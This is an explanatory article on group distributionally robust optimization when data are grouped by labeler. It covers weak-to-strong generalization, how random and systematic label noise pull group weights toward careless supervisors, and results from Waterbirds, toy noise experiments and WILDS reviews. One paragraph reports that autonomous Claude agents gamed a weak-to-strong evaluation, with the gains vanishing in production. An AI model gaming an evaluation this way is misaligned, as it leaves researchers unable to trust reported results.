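# Group distributionally robust optimization over supervisors and its sensitivity to label noise

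## Several supervisors, one student, and training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to lower its error on whichever group of data it fits worst, whereas ordinary training lowers its average error over the whole dataset. Researchers have mostly applied group DRO to groups of inputs, such as photographs of a rare kind. The data can also be grouped by the person or model that labeled it, but then a group may be hard to fit simply because its labels are wrong.

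A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "spam" for an email or "positive" for a film review. A supervisor is any source of labels, human or model, and the student is the model that trains on them. Real datasets seldom have a single supervisor. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) list models of different sizes, hand-written rules, language models acting as judges, and domain experts as sources that may all supply labels at once. They ask which of these a given student should learn from, and how much it should trust each. One possible answer, and a rather surprising one, is group DRO, which gives the most weight to the supervisor whose labels the student fits worst.

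Some notation makes this precise. There are $K$ supervisors, numbered $k = 1, \dots, K$. Supervisor $k$ labels $n_k$ examples, and these examples form supervisor group $k$; the whole dataset has $n = n_1 + \dots + n_K$ examples. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and a label. The student has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a number that grows as the student's prediction for $x$ moves away from $y$. The student's average loss on the labels of supervisor $k$ is

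$$L_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{group } k} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

Supervisors may label the same inputs or different ones. In crowd work, each item often goes to only one worker. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) simulates this by creating a panel of supervisors and keeping one randomly chosen supervisor's label per example. If several supervisors label the same input and disagree, the student cannot match all their labels, because it receives only the input $x$ and not which supervisor's label to predict.

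### Weak-to-strong generalization

The supervisors may well be less capable than the student. A student that trains on a weaker supervisor's labels can nevertheless end up outperforming that supervisor, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI who wanted to know how people could someday supervise models more capable than themselves. In their experiments a small model stands in for the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For a ceiling, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between its supervisor and that ceiling:

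$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

In one image-classification test, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered about 41.5% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. On language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Burns and colleagues suggest that students can outperform their supervisors because the large model has already picked up the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and the labels only have to elicit it.

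Later results are higher but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a study with a very small supervisor and a somewhat larger student. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and a team of autonomous Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more. Anthropic reported that the agents gamed the evaluation in ways its researchers had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production.

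The basic experiment has one supervisor. Several supervisors may make mistakes on different inputs, so a student could in principle learn from each one where the others fail. *EnsemW2S* (2025) offers some evidence for this, reporting that a student trained on labels from a combined set of weak models beat a student trained on labels from a single one.

### Pooled training and the worst group

The plainest way to use all $K$ supervisors is to put every labeled example in one heap and minimize the average loss. This is pooled training, which the machine-learning literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM). Sorting the average by supervisor gives

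$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, L_k(\theta),$$

so a supervisor's influence is proportional to the number of labels it supplied. A designer can also replace the shares $n_k/n$ with other fixed weights, and *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) uses such a weighted sum as a baseline for training one strong model on several weak ones.

Pooled training is a sensible default, but a small group barely affects the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to show this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, and the model had to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Bird type and background define four groups,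 and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images.

A model can do well on such data by classifying the background and ignoring the bird. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land would raise its average training error by just over one percentage point. The pooled model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

Group DRO replaces the average with a maximum:

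$$\min_\theta \; \max_{k} \; L_k(\theta).$$

Now only the worst-fitted group counts, however few examples it has. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, connect this objective with the criterion of the philosopher John Rawls, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. An equivalent form uses group weights $q_1, \dots, q_K$, which are nonnegative and sum to one:

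$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, L_k(\theta).$$

For any given student, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the two forms agree. Pooled training uses the same weighted sum but fixes $q_k = n_k/n$ in advance, while group DRO shifts the weights toward the groups with high loss during training.

On Waterbirds, after a search over training settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 91.4% accuracy on the worst group with group DRO and 63.7% with pooled training. Average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 93.5% against 97.0%. They also found that group DRO loses its advantage when a large neural network memorizes its training set, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and selecting the largest has little effect. This becomes important with bad labels. On a dataset of celebrity faces, both methods got 41.1% on the worst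 group with default settings. Limiting the fit, with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early, raised group DRO above 86% there but did not help pooled training.

### When each group is one supervisor's labels

The groups in the formula can be defined by supervisor instead of by kind of input. If group $k$ is everything that supervisor $k$ labeled, group DRO trains the student to do as well as possible on the labels of the supervisor it fits worst.

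Splitting the data by supervisor takes little work, because a labeling pipeline can record who labeled each example. Other groupings can be harder to obtain. Lokhande and colleagues worry about data where people withhold their gender or race, or where someone would have to sort tumors into subtypes by hand. Burns and colleagues mention group DRO among the remedies for known biases and describe weak supervision as a harder case, because the bias in a weak supervisor's labels is unknown. Splitting by supervisor requires only a suspicion that the supervisors differ, not a theory of what is wrong with the data.

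Group DRO over supervisors is meant to keep any one supervisor's knowledge from being drowned out. Suppose several crowd workers and one pharmacist label answers to questions about drug interactions, and the pharmacist supplies 2% of the labels. Pooled training gives those labels a 2% share of the objective, but under group DRO they dominate it whenever the student fits them worse than any other supervisor's labels. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) raises a similar concern about majority voting and averaging, which work when most supervisors are right but work poorly when only one or a few have the relevant insight.

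Their own method for using specialists, though, does nearly the opposite of group DRO. For each example, they pick the supervisor whose label is closest to the student's current prediction, and they discard labels that look inconsistent with the student's. Group DRO would instead shift weight toward the supervisor whose labels are furthest from the student's predictions. Their method beat training on a single supervisor by over 15% on an image benchmark. Both approaches are meant to preserve scarce expertise, but they differ on whether disagreement with the student is a sign of knowledge the student lacks or of a supervisor's mistake.

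Group DRO over supervisors may give the most weight to the least reliable one, because that supervisor can have the highest loss. If a worker who clicks at random replaced the pharmacist, group DRO would weight that worker's 2% just as heavily. Waterbirds did not have this problem, since its labels came from species annotations and a high loss on waterbirds over land meant that training had neglected them. With supervisors, a high loss could come from neglect in training, difficult inputs, bad labels, or disagreement over a question with no single right answer.

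Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) demonstrate the failure in *Focus on the Common Good* with a toy problem that has two input features. They trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, with 20% of the training labels flipped in one of the large groups. The classifier was too simple to memorize the flipped labels, so the loss on that group stayed above the others, and group DRO trained on that group alone. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their alternative method, which favors groups whose updates also help the other groups. They saw the same pattern with a deep network trained on images of handwritten digits. They didn't choose the groups to represent supervisors, but one careless supervisor among three would also produce correct labels in two groups and corrupted labels in the third.

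### Random error, systematic error and the loss floor

Unreliable supervisors can make different kinds of mistakes, which affect a student quite differently. Random errors don't depend on the input. For example, a worker sorting film reviews into positive and negative might press the wrong key one time in ten, on long and short reviews alike. A student with enough examples can still learn the right answer, because the errors follow no pattern and nine labels in ten are correct.

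Systematic errors are mistakes that a supervisor makes consistently on certain inputs. For example, a worker who reads only the opening paragraph marks as negative every review that starts with a complaint and ends in praise. A student can learn this habit as easily as it learns the task, so low loss on this worker's labels may mean that it has learned the habit.

Burns and colleagues built sets of labels with equal accuracy but different mistakes. In one set they flipped the labels of randomly chosen examples, and in another they flipped the labels of the examples with the longest prompts. When the flips were random, the student often kept improving throughout training. When the flips were on the longest prompts, it learned the errors much faster. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made copying trivial, and the average PGR fell from around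 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

Li and Cai reach a related conclusion mathematically, for squared loss and students that learn linearly from their labels. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the large component of the supervisors' error. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) similarly uses separate terms for error from label noise and error from spurious correlations. Real supervisors usually make both kinds of error, and Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's mistakes depend on the input and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

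Random errors also limit how low the student's loss can go. The loss floor of supervisor $k$, written $L_k^*$, is the lowest average loss that any model in the student's class can reach on that supervisor's labels without memorizing them. In practice this means the loss on fresh labels from the same supervisor. Take a supervisor who answers yes-or-no questions and flips one label in five at random, and let the loss be cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the label. The best possible student puts 80% on the correct answer every time, and its average loss is

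$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.50.$$

Further training on these labels can't bring the loss below 0.50. A second supervisor might also be wrong on one question in five, but always on the longest fifth. If the student's class can represent the rule "flip the answer when the question is long", this supervisor's labels are fully predictable and the floor is close to zero. Although the two supervisors are equally accurate, group DRO will tend to put more weight on the one who errs at random, because the loss on that supervisor's labels has a higher floor.

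*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) studies regret, or excess risk, which is the gap between a group's loss and its floor. It finds that worst-case training tends to concentrate on the noisier data when noise levels differ. A group can also have a high floor when its labels are correct. For example, a grandmaster who always labels chess positions with the best move will still have a high floor if the student's model class is too limited to predict those moves.

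## How group DRO moves weight to the supervisor with the highest loss

A supervisor's loss floor affects the student only through the rule that turns losses into group weights. The simplest rule would train at every step on the group with the highest current loss. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each example.

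### One training step

The algorithm has two step sizes. The weight step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the group weights move, and the learning rate $\eta_\theta$ controls how fast the student's parameters move. Suppose every supervisor starts with the same weight, $q_k = 1/K$. One step, as Sagawa and colleagues set it out, then goes like this:

1. Pick one of the $K$ supervisors at random, each with the same probability.
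2. Draw an example $(x, y)$ from that supervisor's group and compute the student's loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$.
3. Multiply that supervisor's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$.
4. Divide all $K$ weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Update the student on the example, with the supervisor's new weight as a multiplier: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_k \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

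In practice they use small batches instead of single examples, and the extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

The random pick in step 1 already makes a difference. It ignores how many labels each supervisor supplied, so a pharmacist with 2% of the labels comes up as often as anyone else. Even if the weights never moved, this would be a different method from pooled training. Sagawa and colleagues tested that simpler method too, sampling every group equally often and leaving the weights alone. Besides Waterbirds and the celebrity faces, they used a dataset of sentence pairs, where the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its rarest group has 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

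| Dataset | Pooled training | Equal sampling, fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling accounts for most of the gain. On the sentence pairs, it does slightly worse than pooled training, and the whole gain comes from the moving weights. Sagawa and colleagues think equal sampling overemphasized the rare group there, which hurt performance on the other groups.

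When the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some set of fixed weights has the group DRO student among its best solutions, so a designer who guessed those weights could sometimes do without the algorithm. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and without convexity such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a toy case with two data points where group DRO's solution has a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

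### Two supervisors, worked through

Take two supervisors who answer yes-or-no questions. A careless one flips 20% of the labels at random and a careful one flips 5%. The student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every question. Its loss is then $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.223$ when the label is correct and $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.609$ when the label is flipped. For a supervisor who flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the average loss is

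$$-\ln 0.8 + \varepsilon \ln \frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 0.223 + 1.386\,\varepsilon,$$

which gives 0.500 for the careless supervisor and 0.292 for the careful one.

Set the weight step size to 0.01. A correct label multiplies its supervisor's weight by about 1.002, and a flipped label multiplies it by about 1.016. These factors are tiny, but they compound, and the careless supervisor collects the larger one four times as often. After $N$ updates of each weight, the ratio of the careless supervisor's weight to the careful one's is on average close to

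$$\exp(0.01 \times N \times 0.208).$$

At $N = 1{,}000$ the ratio is 8, so the careless supervisor holds 8/9 of the weight, or about 89%. At $N = 2{,}000$ the ratio is 64 and the share is 98%. The algorithm above picks one supervisor per step, so it needs about 2,000 steps to reach the first ratio and 4,000 to reach the second, or half as many if every batch contains labels from both supervisors. At the first ratio, an example from the careful supervisor changes the student an eighth as much as an example from the careless one with the same gradient. At the second, it changes the student a sixty-fourth as much.

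The step size affects only how fast the weight moves. The careless supervisor's weight reaches 90% after about 10,600 updates of each weight at a step size of 0.001, 1,060 at 0.01, and 106 at 0.1. Piratla and colleagues searched over step sizes from 0.001 to 1, so all three are realistic. For comparison, Sagawa and colleagues trained their longest Waterbirds runs for 300 passes over the data in batches of 128, or roughly 11,000 batches.

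If the student is more confident and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.8, each flipped label adds more loss. The gap between the two supervisors' losses grows from 0.208 to 0.442, and the careless supervisor holds about 99% of the weight after 1,000 updates of each.

The example holds the student fixed, but a real student changes as the weights change. If the careful supervisor's loss were high because the student had seen too few of that supervisor's labels, extra weight would lower the loss, the other supervisor's weight would start growing faster, and the shift would correct itself. The careless supervisor's loss is high because of random flips and is already at its floor of 0.50, so further training can't lower it and that supervisor's weight keeps growing. The algorithm uses only the loss, so it treats both cases the same way. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025)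 makes a similar point about data from several domains, where label noise and domain differences look alike in the loss values.

The weights also carry their history with them. Starting from equal weights, the share of each supervisor is

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(\eta_q S_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\eta_q S_j)},$$

where $S_k$ is the running total of the losses on the examples drawn from supervisor $k$. No loss is below zero, so step 3 never shrinks a weight. A supervisor loses share only while others have higher losses. A supervisor that looked bad early in training therefore keeps its lead when its loss has merely caught up with the others, and the lead disappears only after the others have been worse for long enough.

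Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the student's parameters averaged over training steps approach the lowest possible worst-group loss. Their bound on the remaining gap after $T$ steps is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ and, apart from a logarithmic term, to the number of groups, so ten times as many supervisors would need about a hundred times as many steps for the same guarantee. They worked with four or six groups, and with 64 in one extra experiment, while a crowdsourcing project can have hundreds of workers. More importantly, the guarantee covers only how close the student gets to the lowest worst-group loss, and when one supervisor is careless, a student that reaches this minimum favors that supervisor.

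### Memorization hides the noise, and regularization exposes it

All of this assumes the student can't fit the flipped labels. When a large network memorizes them, the factor in step 3 falls to nearly $\exp(0) = 1$ and the weights barely change.

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments at standard settings, the models memorized the training data, so group DRO had almost no advantage over empirical risk minimization on the celebrity faces or the sentence pairs. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy against 60.0%, although both methods had fitted the training set perfectly. That lead may reflect how training proceeded before the losses approached zero.

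Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, leaves differences in training loss between groups, so group DRO can shift weight to the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large parameters from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds. The pooled model could no longer fit every group, and its accuracy on the smallest group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% on unseen data. The group DRO model kept 97.5% training accuracy on its worst group and reached 84.6% on unseen data. Stopping after a single pass over the data had a similar effect, with 6.7% for pooled training and 86.0% for group DRO. On the sentence pairs, the stronger penalty did not help, but stopping early did, with 66.0% for pooled training and 77.7% for group DRO.

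When the groups are supervisors, the strong regularization that lets group DRO find a neglected supervisor also makes it move weight to a careless one. Suppose a careless supervisor flipped 20% of the labels. An unregularized student memorizes the flips, so they don't show up in its training loss. A strongly regularized student can't memorize them, so its training accuracy on that supervisor stays near 80% and its loss stays near 0.50 or above, and the weight update responds to that loss.

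Early stopping is a partial exception because it also limits how far the weights can move. One pass over Waterbirds is about 37 batches. In the two-supervisor example, with both supervisors in every batch, 37 updates at a weight step size of 0.01 would raise the careless supervisor's share from 50% to only 52%, which amounts to equal sampling. At a step size of 1, the same 37 updates would raise it to more than 99.9%. Stopping early therefore protects the student only when the weights also move slowly.

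### Supervisors with few labels

Small groups have the opposite problem because a student can memorize a few labels even when it can't memorize the whole dataset. In the strongly regularized Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on unseen data than on training data in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest. A small group's training loss is therefore misleadingly low, and group DRO gives the group too little weight.

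Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to each group's loss before they compare the groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_k \left\{ L_k(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_k}} \right\}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of labels in group $k$ and $C$ is a constant that the designer tunes. The added term doesn't depend on the student's parameters, so it has no gradient and only changes which group gets the weight. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The gain on the celebrity faces was about one point. The best value of $C$ on Waterbirds was 2. At 4, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

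With $C = 2$, this term adds 0.20 to the loss of a supervisor with 100 labels and 0.02 to the loss of a supervisor with 10,000. The difference of 0.18 is nearly as large as the 0.208 gap that label noise created between the careless and careful supervisors. If the careful supervisor has 100 labels and the careless one has 10,000, the two effects nearly cancel, and the adjusted losses are 0.492 for the careful supervisor and 0.520 for the careless one. If the sizes are reversed, the effects add, and the adjusted losses are 0.312 and 0.700. The careless supervisor then holds about 98% of the weight after 1,000 updates of each, compared with 89% without the term.

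The adjustment works as intended when small supervisors are about as reliable as large ones. In a crowd where many workers have labeled a few dozen items each, it shifts weight toward those who labeled the fewest. Piratla and colleagues searched values of $C$ up to 20, and at 20 a supervisor with 100 labels would have 2.0 added to its loss. A student that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions has a loss of 0.69, so at that setting the weights would depend almost entirely on the number of labels.

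Even without the adjustment, a tiny group can take a large share of the weight. Piratla and colleagues gave three groups slightly different labeling rules, each rotated 30 degrees from the one before. The first and middle groups had 499 examples each, and the last had 2. Group DRO split its weight evenly between the two outer groups and gave the middle one nothing, so a supervisor with two labels would have had half the weight. The worst-group test loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for their own method, which put most of its weight on the middle group.

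### When one group is noisier than the others

The clearest test with label noise is the toy experiment by Piratla and colleagues from the previous section, in which group DRO put all its weight on the one group with 20% of its labels flipped. Each input had two random features, and the true label depended on whether their sum was positive. Training ran for 400 passes over the data. Only training labels were flipped, so the test losses measure the student's predictions against the correct labels.

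The student therefore learned only from that group's 450 labels, about 90 of which were wrong, and did not use the other 550, which were all correct. Pooled training would have used all 1,000 labels, including the same 90 wrong ones. Group DRO had a higher worst-group test loss than the paper's alternative method, 0.35 against 0.25. Its learned classifier also varied more between runs, with a variance of 1.88 over six runs against 0.32 for the alternative.

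Training on flipped labels makes a student less confident, so part of the gap in test loss could come from that rather than from wrong answers. The version with handwritten digits measured accuracy instead. A deep network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with groups of 4,900, 4,900 and 200 images. Group DRO got 85.9% on its worst group and the alternative got 88.8%, so at least some of the damage came from more wrong answers.

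The noise in the digits experiment was much heavier than 20%. Piratla and colleagues write that they randomly flipped all the labels in the first group, which could mean that each label was chosen at random or that every label was reversed. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), a thesis that retells the experiment, uses nearly the same words. Either way, a student trained on that group alone could do no better than chance, and 86% is far above chance. One likely reason is that Piratla and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on a validation set with correct labels, which isn't possible for someone who has only the supervisors' own labels.

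Evidence from real data is weaker. Piratla and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data. Group DRO was far better than pooled training at classifying toxic comments, with 70.0% against 56.0% on the worst group. It was worse on the other four measurements, which came from tumor images and two kinds of satellite images. For tumor images, and for estimates of wealth in places seen during training, the difference was well within the variation between runs. For wealth in new countries, the worst-region correlation with the true values was 0.39 against 0.45, a gap about as large as the standard deviation. For land use, accuracy in the worst region was 30.8% against 32.3%, a gap larger than either method's standard deviation. Piratla and colleagues liken the satellite datasets to their noise experiment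 because label quality probably differs between places. The comparison is plausible for wealth, where the groups were the rural and urban areas of different countries. It fits less well for land use, where the training groups were the years in which the images were taken. If label errors vary by region, every year contains some of them, and no group need be noisier than the rest.

### When every group is equally noisy

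Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, reach a more favorable conclusion about group DRO and label noise. They flip labels at the same rate in every group.

Equal noise, by contrast, slows the weights without changing their direction when the student is equally confident on two groups. Flipping a share $r$ of all binary labels then multiplies the gap between the two groups' losses by $1 - 2r$. At 25% noise, the gap is half as large as it would be with correct labels, and the same group still has the higher loss.

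Qiao and Low tested this on images of digits whose color matched the label for 90% of the images in one training group and 80% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. A student that relied on color would therefore misclassify most of the test images. Such a student has a higher loss on the 80% group, so group DRO gives that group more weight, which is useful because color predicts the label less reliably there. After 5,000 training steps on noisy data, group DRO was clearly ahead of pooled training but slightly behind two methods that directly penalize differences between the groups.

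Unequal label noise could undo the benefit. Suppose all the labels in the 80% group are correct and 12.5% of the labels in the 90% group are flipped. Color then matches the label for 80% of the images in both groups, so a student that relies on color has the same loss on each. With more flips than that, the weight moves to the 90% group, where color was the better predictor before the flips.

Qiao and Low also explain why noise is harmful even when it is equal. A large network can fit its training data with a shortcut, such as color, and memorize the examples where the shortcut fails. Or it can learn the real rule and memorize only the flipped labels. If the shortcut agrees with the true label on a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, the shortcut leaves

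$$n(1 - \gamma)(1 - 2r)$$

more examples to memorize than the real rule does. With 1,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, that is 10 extra examples when the labels are clean and 5 when a quarter of them are flipped. Noise makes the shortcut cheaper by comparison, and the minority groups, where the shortcut fails, pay for it. In their simulation the error on the minority groups rose much faster with noise than the error on the majority.

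Group DRO's resistance to label noise in the digits experiment didn't last. When Qiao and Low trained for 20,000 steps with 25% noise, group DRO memorized the flipped labels, as pooled training did. Their explanation is that group DRO doesn't penalize memorizing, but its focus on the worst group slows memorization down. This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found about early stopping.

The advantage mostly disappeared on photographs. *Understanding Domain Generalization* reports worst-group accuracy, in percent, with clean labels and with 10% of the training labels flipped. The baseline minimizes the average loss but, unlike plain pooled training, also has the group information. The variants marked with a plus sign replace the original four groups with two mixed groups.

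| Dataset | Baseline, clean | Group DRO, clean | Baseline, 10% flipped | Group DRO, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 84.9 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 | 82.6 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Celebrity faces | 88.1 | 87.6 | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| Celebrity faces+ | 71.7 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 61.7 |

The flips lowered both methods' scores by about 25 points on two of the datasets, and group DRO was no more robust than the baseline. Qiao and Low caution that their group DRO scores are well below the published ones, so a wider search over settings might change this result. They also suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so have less time to memorize.

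Their results are compatible with those of Piratla and colleagues because the two concern different kinds of noise. Equal noise is a fair model of supervisors with similar error rates, such as copies of one model that differ only in their random starting point. A pool of crowd workers, rules and language models is likely to have unequal error rates, so the toy experiment with one noisy group is the better guide there.

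### Choosing the settings

Group DRO needs a weight step size, a value of $C$, a penalty strength and a stopping point. Researchers usually choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set with equal numbers of the two backgrounds for each type of bird, and warned that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed one.

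Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a harder case on image datasets, with little data, very strong shortcuts, and validation sets as skewed as the training sets. They used group DRO to repair a model that already relied on a shortcut, instead of training with it from the start, so their comparison is not a direct rerun of the original experiments. Methods built on explanation techniques, which identify what a model bases its decisions on, generally outperformed the two methods without them, including group DRO. They also concluded that the validation sets had too few examples from the small groups for choosing settings reliably.

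Group DRO also needs group labels, but this is mostly not an obstacle when the groups are supervisors, because the pipeline records who labeled what. Validation becomes harder, because a supervisor with 40 labels can spare only a few for it, and those contain the same kinds of mistakes as the rest. If one supervisor flips 20% of the labels and another flips 5%, a student that is always right scores about 80% on the first supervisor's validation labels and 95% on the second's. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would then rely on the labels of the supervisor who makes more mistakes.

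## Telling unreliable labels from hard inputs

The loss on one supervisor's labels depends on both how hard the questions are and how reliable the labels are. Separating the two requires extra information, such as several labels on the same question or a few checked answers.

### Three parts of a supervisor's loss

Take yes-or-no questions with one correct answer each, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to the correct answer to question $x$. The loss is $-\ln p(x)$ on a correct label and $-\ln(1-p(x))$ on a wrong one. A wrong label therefore costs more than a correct one by

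$$m(x) = \ln \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}.$$

This margin is large when the student is confidently right, zero when it gives both answers equal probability, and negative when it favors the wrong answer.

Suppose supervisor $k$ slips at random on a share $\varepsilon_k$ of the questions. The supervisor also has a habit of giving the wrong answer to certain questions, and $b_k(x)$ is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Averaged over the random slips, the student's loss on this supervisor's labels is

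$$L_k = \underbrace{\overline{-\ln p(x)}}_{\text{difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon_k\, \overline{m(x)}}_{\text{random error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1 - 2\varepsilon_k)\, \overline{b_k(x)\, m(x)}}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where each bar is an average over the questions in supervisor group $k$. The factor $1 - 2\varepsilon_k$ appears because a random slip on one of the habitual questions produces the correct answer.

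Difficulty is the loss the student would have if every label in the group were correct. Random error adds to this loss in proportion to the slip rate. The third part is positive when the student is right on questions the supervisor consistently gets wrong. If the student has learned to make the same mistakes, $m(x)$ is negative on those questions, and the third part cancels the difficulty those mistakes create, so the loss stays low.

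### Random and specialist assignment

If a pipeline assigns questions to supervisors at random, every group has the same mix of questions, apart from chance variation. Difficulty and average margin are then equal across groups, so any remaining difference in loss comes from the labels. The group weights can therefore respond only to the labels, not to hard inputs.

When every supervisor's group has the same share of a rare kind of question, no choice of group weights can raise that share. Group DRO then loses the benefit it had on Waterbirds, where extra weight on one group meant extra training on a neglected kind of image.

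When supervisors are specialists, the pipeline sends hard questions to the people who are best at them, so difficulty varies with the supervisor. Suppose the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. A careful supervisor mislabels 5% of questions and a careless one 20%, but neither makes systematic errors, so the disagreement part is zero.

| Assignment | Supervisor | Questions | Difficulty | Random error | Loss |
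|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Careful | Half easy, half hard | 0.308 | 0.065 | 0.373 |
| Random | Careless | Half easy, half hard | 0.308 | 0.260 | 0.568 |
| Specialist | Careful | All hard | 0.511 | 0.020 | 0.531 |
| Specialist | Careless | All easy | 0.105 | 0.439 | 0.545 |

Under random assignment, the careless supervisor's loss is 0.195 higher than the other's. With a weight step size of 0.01 and 1,000 updates of each weight, the careless supervisor ends up with 88% of the weight. Under specialist assignment, the two losses are almost equal and the weights stay near 53% and 47%, although the specialist's loss comes mostly from hard questions and the generalist's mostly from bad labels. If the generalist slipped on 10% of labels instead of 20%, the specialist would have the higher loss and would get most of the weight.

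Carelessness is also harder to see on hard questions, so a careless specialist could easily go unnoticed. Raising a supervisor's slip rate from 5% to 20% adds 0.330 to the loss on easy questions but only 0.061 on hard ones, because a wrong label adds little loss when the student is already unsure.

Random assignment has a different limitation. A high loss does indicate that a supervisor's labels are unusual, but those labels may be the correct ones. Suppose a tenth of the questions are tricky, and every supervisor except one pharmacist gets them wrong. The student has learned the majority's answer and gives the correct one a probability of 0.1. If all the supervisors slip on 5% of labels, the pharmacist's loss is 0.198 higher than anyone else's, almost the same gap as between the careless and careful supervisors in the table.

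### Reviewers as groups

The closest real test of group DRO over supervisors is a task in the WILDS collection that predicts star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. Each reviewer is a group. *WILDS* (2020) describes a training set of 245,502 reviews with at least 75 from each reviewer, and the main test uses reviewers whom the model has never seen. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that the model does worse on only a tenth of reviewers. The accuracies, in percent, were:

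| Test reviews | Measure | Pooled training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewers | 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| New reviewers | Average | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Reviewers from training | 10th percentile | 57.3 | 55.8 |
| Reviewers from training | Average | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Group DRO did not help the worst-served reviewers and lowered the average by about two points. The half-point difference at the 10th percentile means very little, since each new reviewer has 75 test reviews and one review changes that reviewer's score by 1.3 points.

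Accuracy differed between reviewers by more than chance would explain. Under pooled training, it ranged from 12% for one reviewer to 100% for another. If true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, well above the observed 53.8%.

This is a pure case of specialist assignment, because each reviewer both writes the text and chooses the rating. One reviewer might be difficult to predict because their reviews are vague and give no hint of the stars. Another might disagree with most people, giving three stars where they would give five. *WILDS* mentions the first possibility but leaves it open, because checking it would require training a model only on the reviewers whose ratings are predicted worst, and they have too few reviews. Group DRO may also have struggled because there were more than a thousand groups.

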